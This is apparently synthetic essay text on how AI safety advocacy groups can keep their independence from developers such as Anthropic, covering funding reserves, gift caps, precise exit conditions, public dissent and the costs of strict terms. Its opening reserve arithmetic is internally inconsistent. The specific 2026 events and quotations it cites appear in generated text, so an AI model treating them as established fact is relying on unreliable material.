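The group could save the reserve out of the gifts. To be safe in the worst case, it has to save enough in the first year to cover 18 months of whatever it spends. If it spends S million dollars of the first $2.5 million, then

2.5 − S = 1.5 × S

so S is 1. The group can spend $1 million and has to save $1.5 million. By the same method it can spend $1.6 million in the second year and just under $2 million in the third. A group that wants to be free to leave should therefore hire as if the offer were less than half as large at first. The reserve is useful only if the donors can't reclaim it. It would also be gone if angry members made the group return the money, which the Club's leaders had reason to fear.

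The first question about donors who are former employees is whether they still own shares. Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in early 2026, so people can keep a stake in the company after they leave. Gifts from people who still hold shares should count towards the cap.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, doesn't have that conflict. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. But people who leave that early also give up the money they would need to make large gifts.

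A more likely donor is someone who has sold all their shares in the developer and has no agreement restricting criticism of it. The group could take the whole $2.5 million from such donors without counting it as the developer's money. If the donors acted together, the group would still need the same reserve. If five unrelated donors each gave $500,000 a year, losing one would cost the group only $750,000 over 18 months.

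Current employees are harder to treat as independent of Anthropic. Because the company matches their gifts of shares, a group that refuses Anthropic's money could still receive some through an employee. Any group that accepts shares should sell them at once, or it will have a reason to want the price to rise.

Any single percentage cap would be somewhat arbitrary. A group that studies how models work can probably accept more of Anthropic's money than one that grades Anthropic's safety, for which the right cap may be zero. Brune reached a similar conclusion about gas, writing for the Sierra Club that "we cannot accept money from an industry we need to change."

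### Supporting a practice instead of a company

Pope's tours with McClendon made it awkward for the Club to object when drilling went badly. An AI safety group could instead endorse a practice, such as giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and praise any developer that adopts it. Mowshowitz already takes a similar approach to Anthropic.

Someone would have to keep checking that the developer was doing what it promised, which takes time and access. The developer would also get less from the arrangement, because its competitors could earn the same praise.

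This doesn't work for some decisions. A researcher choosing an employer has to judge the whole company, including how its leaders might act in a crisis that no policy covers. A company could also invite praise for one good practice while neglecting others.

The evidence from gas is mixed. EDF focused on how companies drilled and remained free to become more cautious about gas, but its critics still thought it was making the whole industry look respectable. AI safety groups could avoid this by endorsing practices more narrowly, though that is an inference.

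### Deciding in advance when to leave

A written exit condition might have helped Pope, who set no end date for gas, and Kennedy, who turned against gas only once the drilling boom was well under way. This is also an inference, because there is no sign that any supporter of gas used such a condition.

Advocates could test their terms against Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 by considering a hypothetical group that had backed the company because of its promise to pause. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had to show that it had met the required safeguards for its more dangerous models. If it couldn't, it promised that "we will restrict model deployment and further scaling", although it could use temporary measures that gave equal protection.

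Suppose the group had said it would support Anthropic "while it remains committed to pausing if necessary". On 24 February some members would have argued that the condition had failed, because the promise was gone. Others could have replied that the existing protections were still in place and that the company might still pause. Anthropic confirmed in April that it was still free to pause. Such a vague condition would have required only a discussion, which anyone who wanted to keep supporting Anthropic could have let drag on.

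A precise condition might have read: "Our support ends 60 days after Anthropic withdraws its promise to restrict deployment and scaling, unless it restores the promise or a law imposes the same duty." During the 60 days, the group could have warned its members and donors and asked the company to reconsider. It would then have had to end its support on 25 April. Anthropic's statement that month wouldn't have changed this, since being free to pause is different from promising to.

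To write such a condition, the group would also have had to read the footnotes. GovAI explains that the original 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended the exception to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. A group that wanted an unconditional promise should have reconsidered its support then, 16 months before most people noticed a problem.

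People still disagree about how firm the promise was. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. In the LessWrong discussion of the piece, one commenter replied that the old text clearly presented the promise as unconditional. Anthropic's new policy gives the critics some support, because it describes the old commitments as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

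A group that cared more about conduct could have chosen a different condition, such as leaving if Anthropic released a model without the protections it already had. The February change wouldn't have met that condition, because Anthropic kept those protections.

Precise conditions can become outdated, which is partly why Anthropic rewrote its policy. Anthropic reported that some models had come close to its danger thresholds and that no one could tell whether they had crossed them. Outsiders would find that even harder to judge, so an advocacy group should base its conditions on things it can see, such as the wording of a policy or the release of a model.

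GovAI also notes that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because declaring it could be very costly. An advocacy group without savings would have a similar incentive to decide that its exit condition hadn't been met. The $3.75 million reserve in the first example would make it easier for the group to be honest about whether it had.

Some flexibility is still useful. GovAI's researchers disliked the new policy at first but viewed it more favorably after studying it closely. A group that changed its mind in the same way could offer its support again on new terms, if it publicly explained why.

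### Letting members and branches dissent

The gas case supports letting people disagree in public. When the Club's national leaders restrained the Atlantic Chapter, they made it harder to hear from members who knew a lot about drilling.

A group that backs a developer could let its members, branches and employees oppose the decision openly, as long as they speak in their own names. This would make the group harder to deal with, because a local branch might call for a boycott just after the group's leaders had promised the developer support. The developer could also quote whichever side suited it. The Club had a real interest in keeping a single policy, but it could have done so while letting its New York members argue for a ban.

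Many AI safety organisations have no branches or voting members, so a promise not to punish dissent would mainly protect their employees and the smaller groups that rely on their grants. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that groups which depend on Anthropic wealth will find it harder to say that the company should be constrained, even if everyone involved is honest. The promise also protects an employee less if their next job will probably depend on the same donors.

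### Whether the terms would cost too much

Groups that refuse this money may not find enough elsewhere. Barnes wrote that METR had to compete with AI companies for researchers, and that a lack of funds limited its hiring. If independent groups can't pay competitive salaries, the companies will employ most of the people able to check their work.

METR has nevertheless tightened its rule since then. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. Public First Action had raised at least $60 million from other donors before Anthropic's second gift. But both organisations are prominent, and a small group that wants to halt AI development will find it harder to attract such donors.

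Such groups may not get Anthropic money either. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because "they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient may have had other reasons, but donors who own part of a developer are unlikely to fund people trying to close it. A cap can't help a group that receives no offers, so donors could do more by giving to a fund whose managers own no AI shares and can support the company's critics.

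Under the five terms, most groups would receive less money or spend it later, but they would not have to refuse it all. The invented group offered $2.5 million could still hire people in the first year, though fewer of them.

Strict terms might also drive away the one developer willing to listen. EDF needed gas companies to let researchers onto their sites, and AI evaluators need access to models before release. A developer could choose a less demanding partner.

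METR's experience suggests that refusing developers' money needn't end cooperation with them. METR's *Why donate?* lists a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside developers, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Developers also have reasons to want independent partners. Anthropic has promised that the outside reviewers of its risk reports will be free of major conflicts of interest, so it needs some groups that its employees don't fund.

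METR has an advantage, though, because developers want its evaluations to be credible. An advocacy group offers a company less, and publishing an exit condition threatens the company with an embarrassing departure. Disclosure and open dissent are less likely to end the relationship because they ask almost nothing of the developer. The group can at least show the company the wording of the exit condition before offering any support, so that both know what would end that support.
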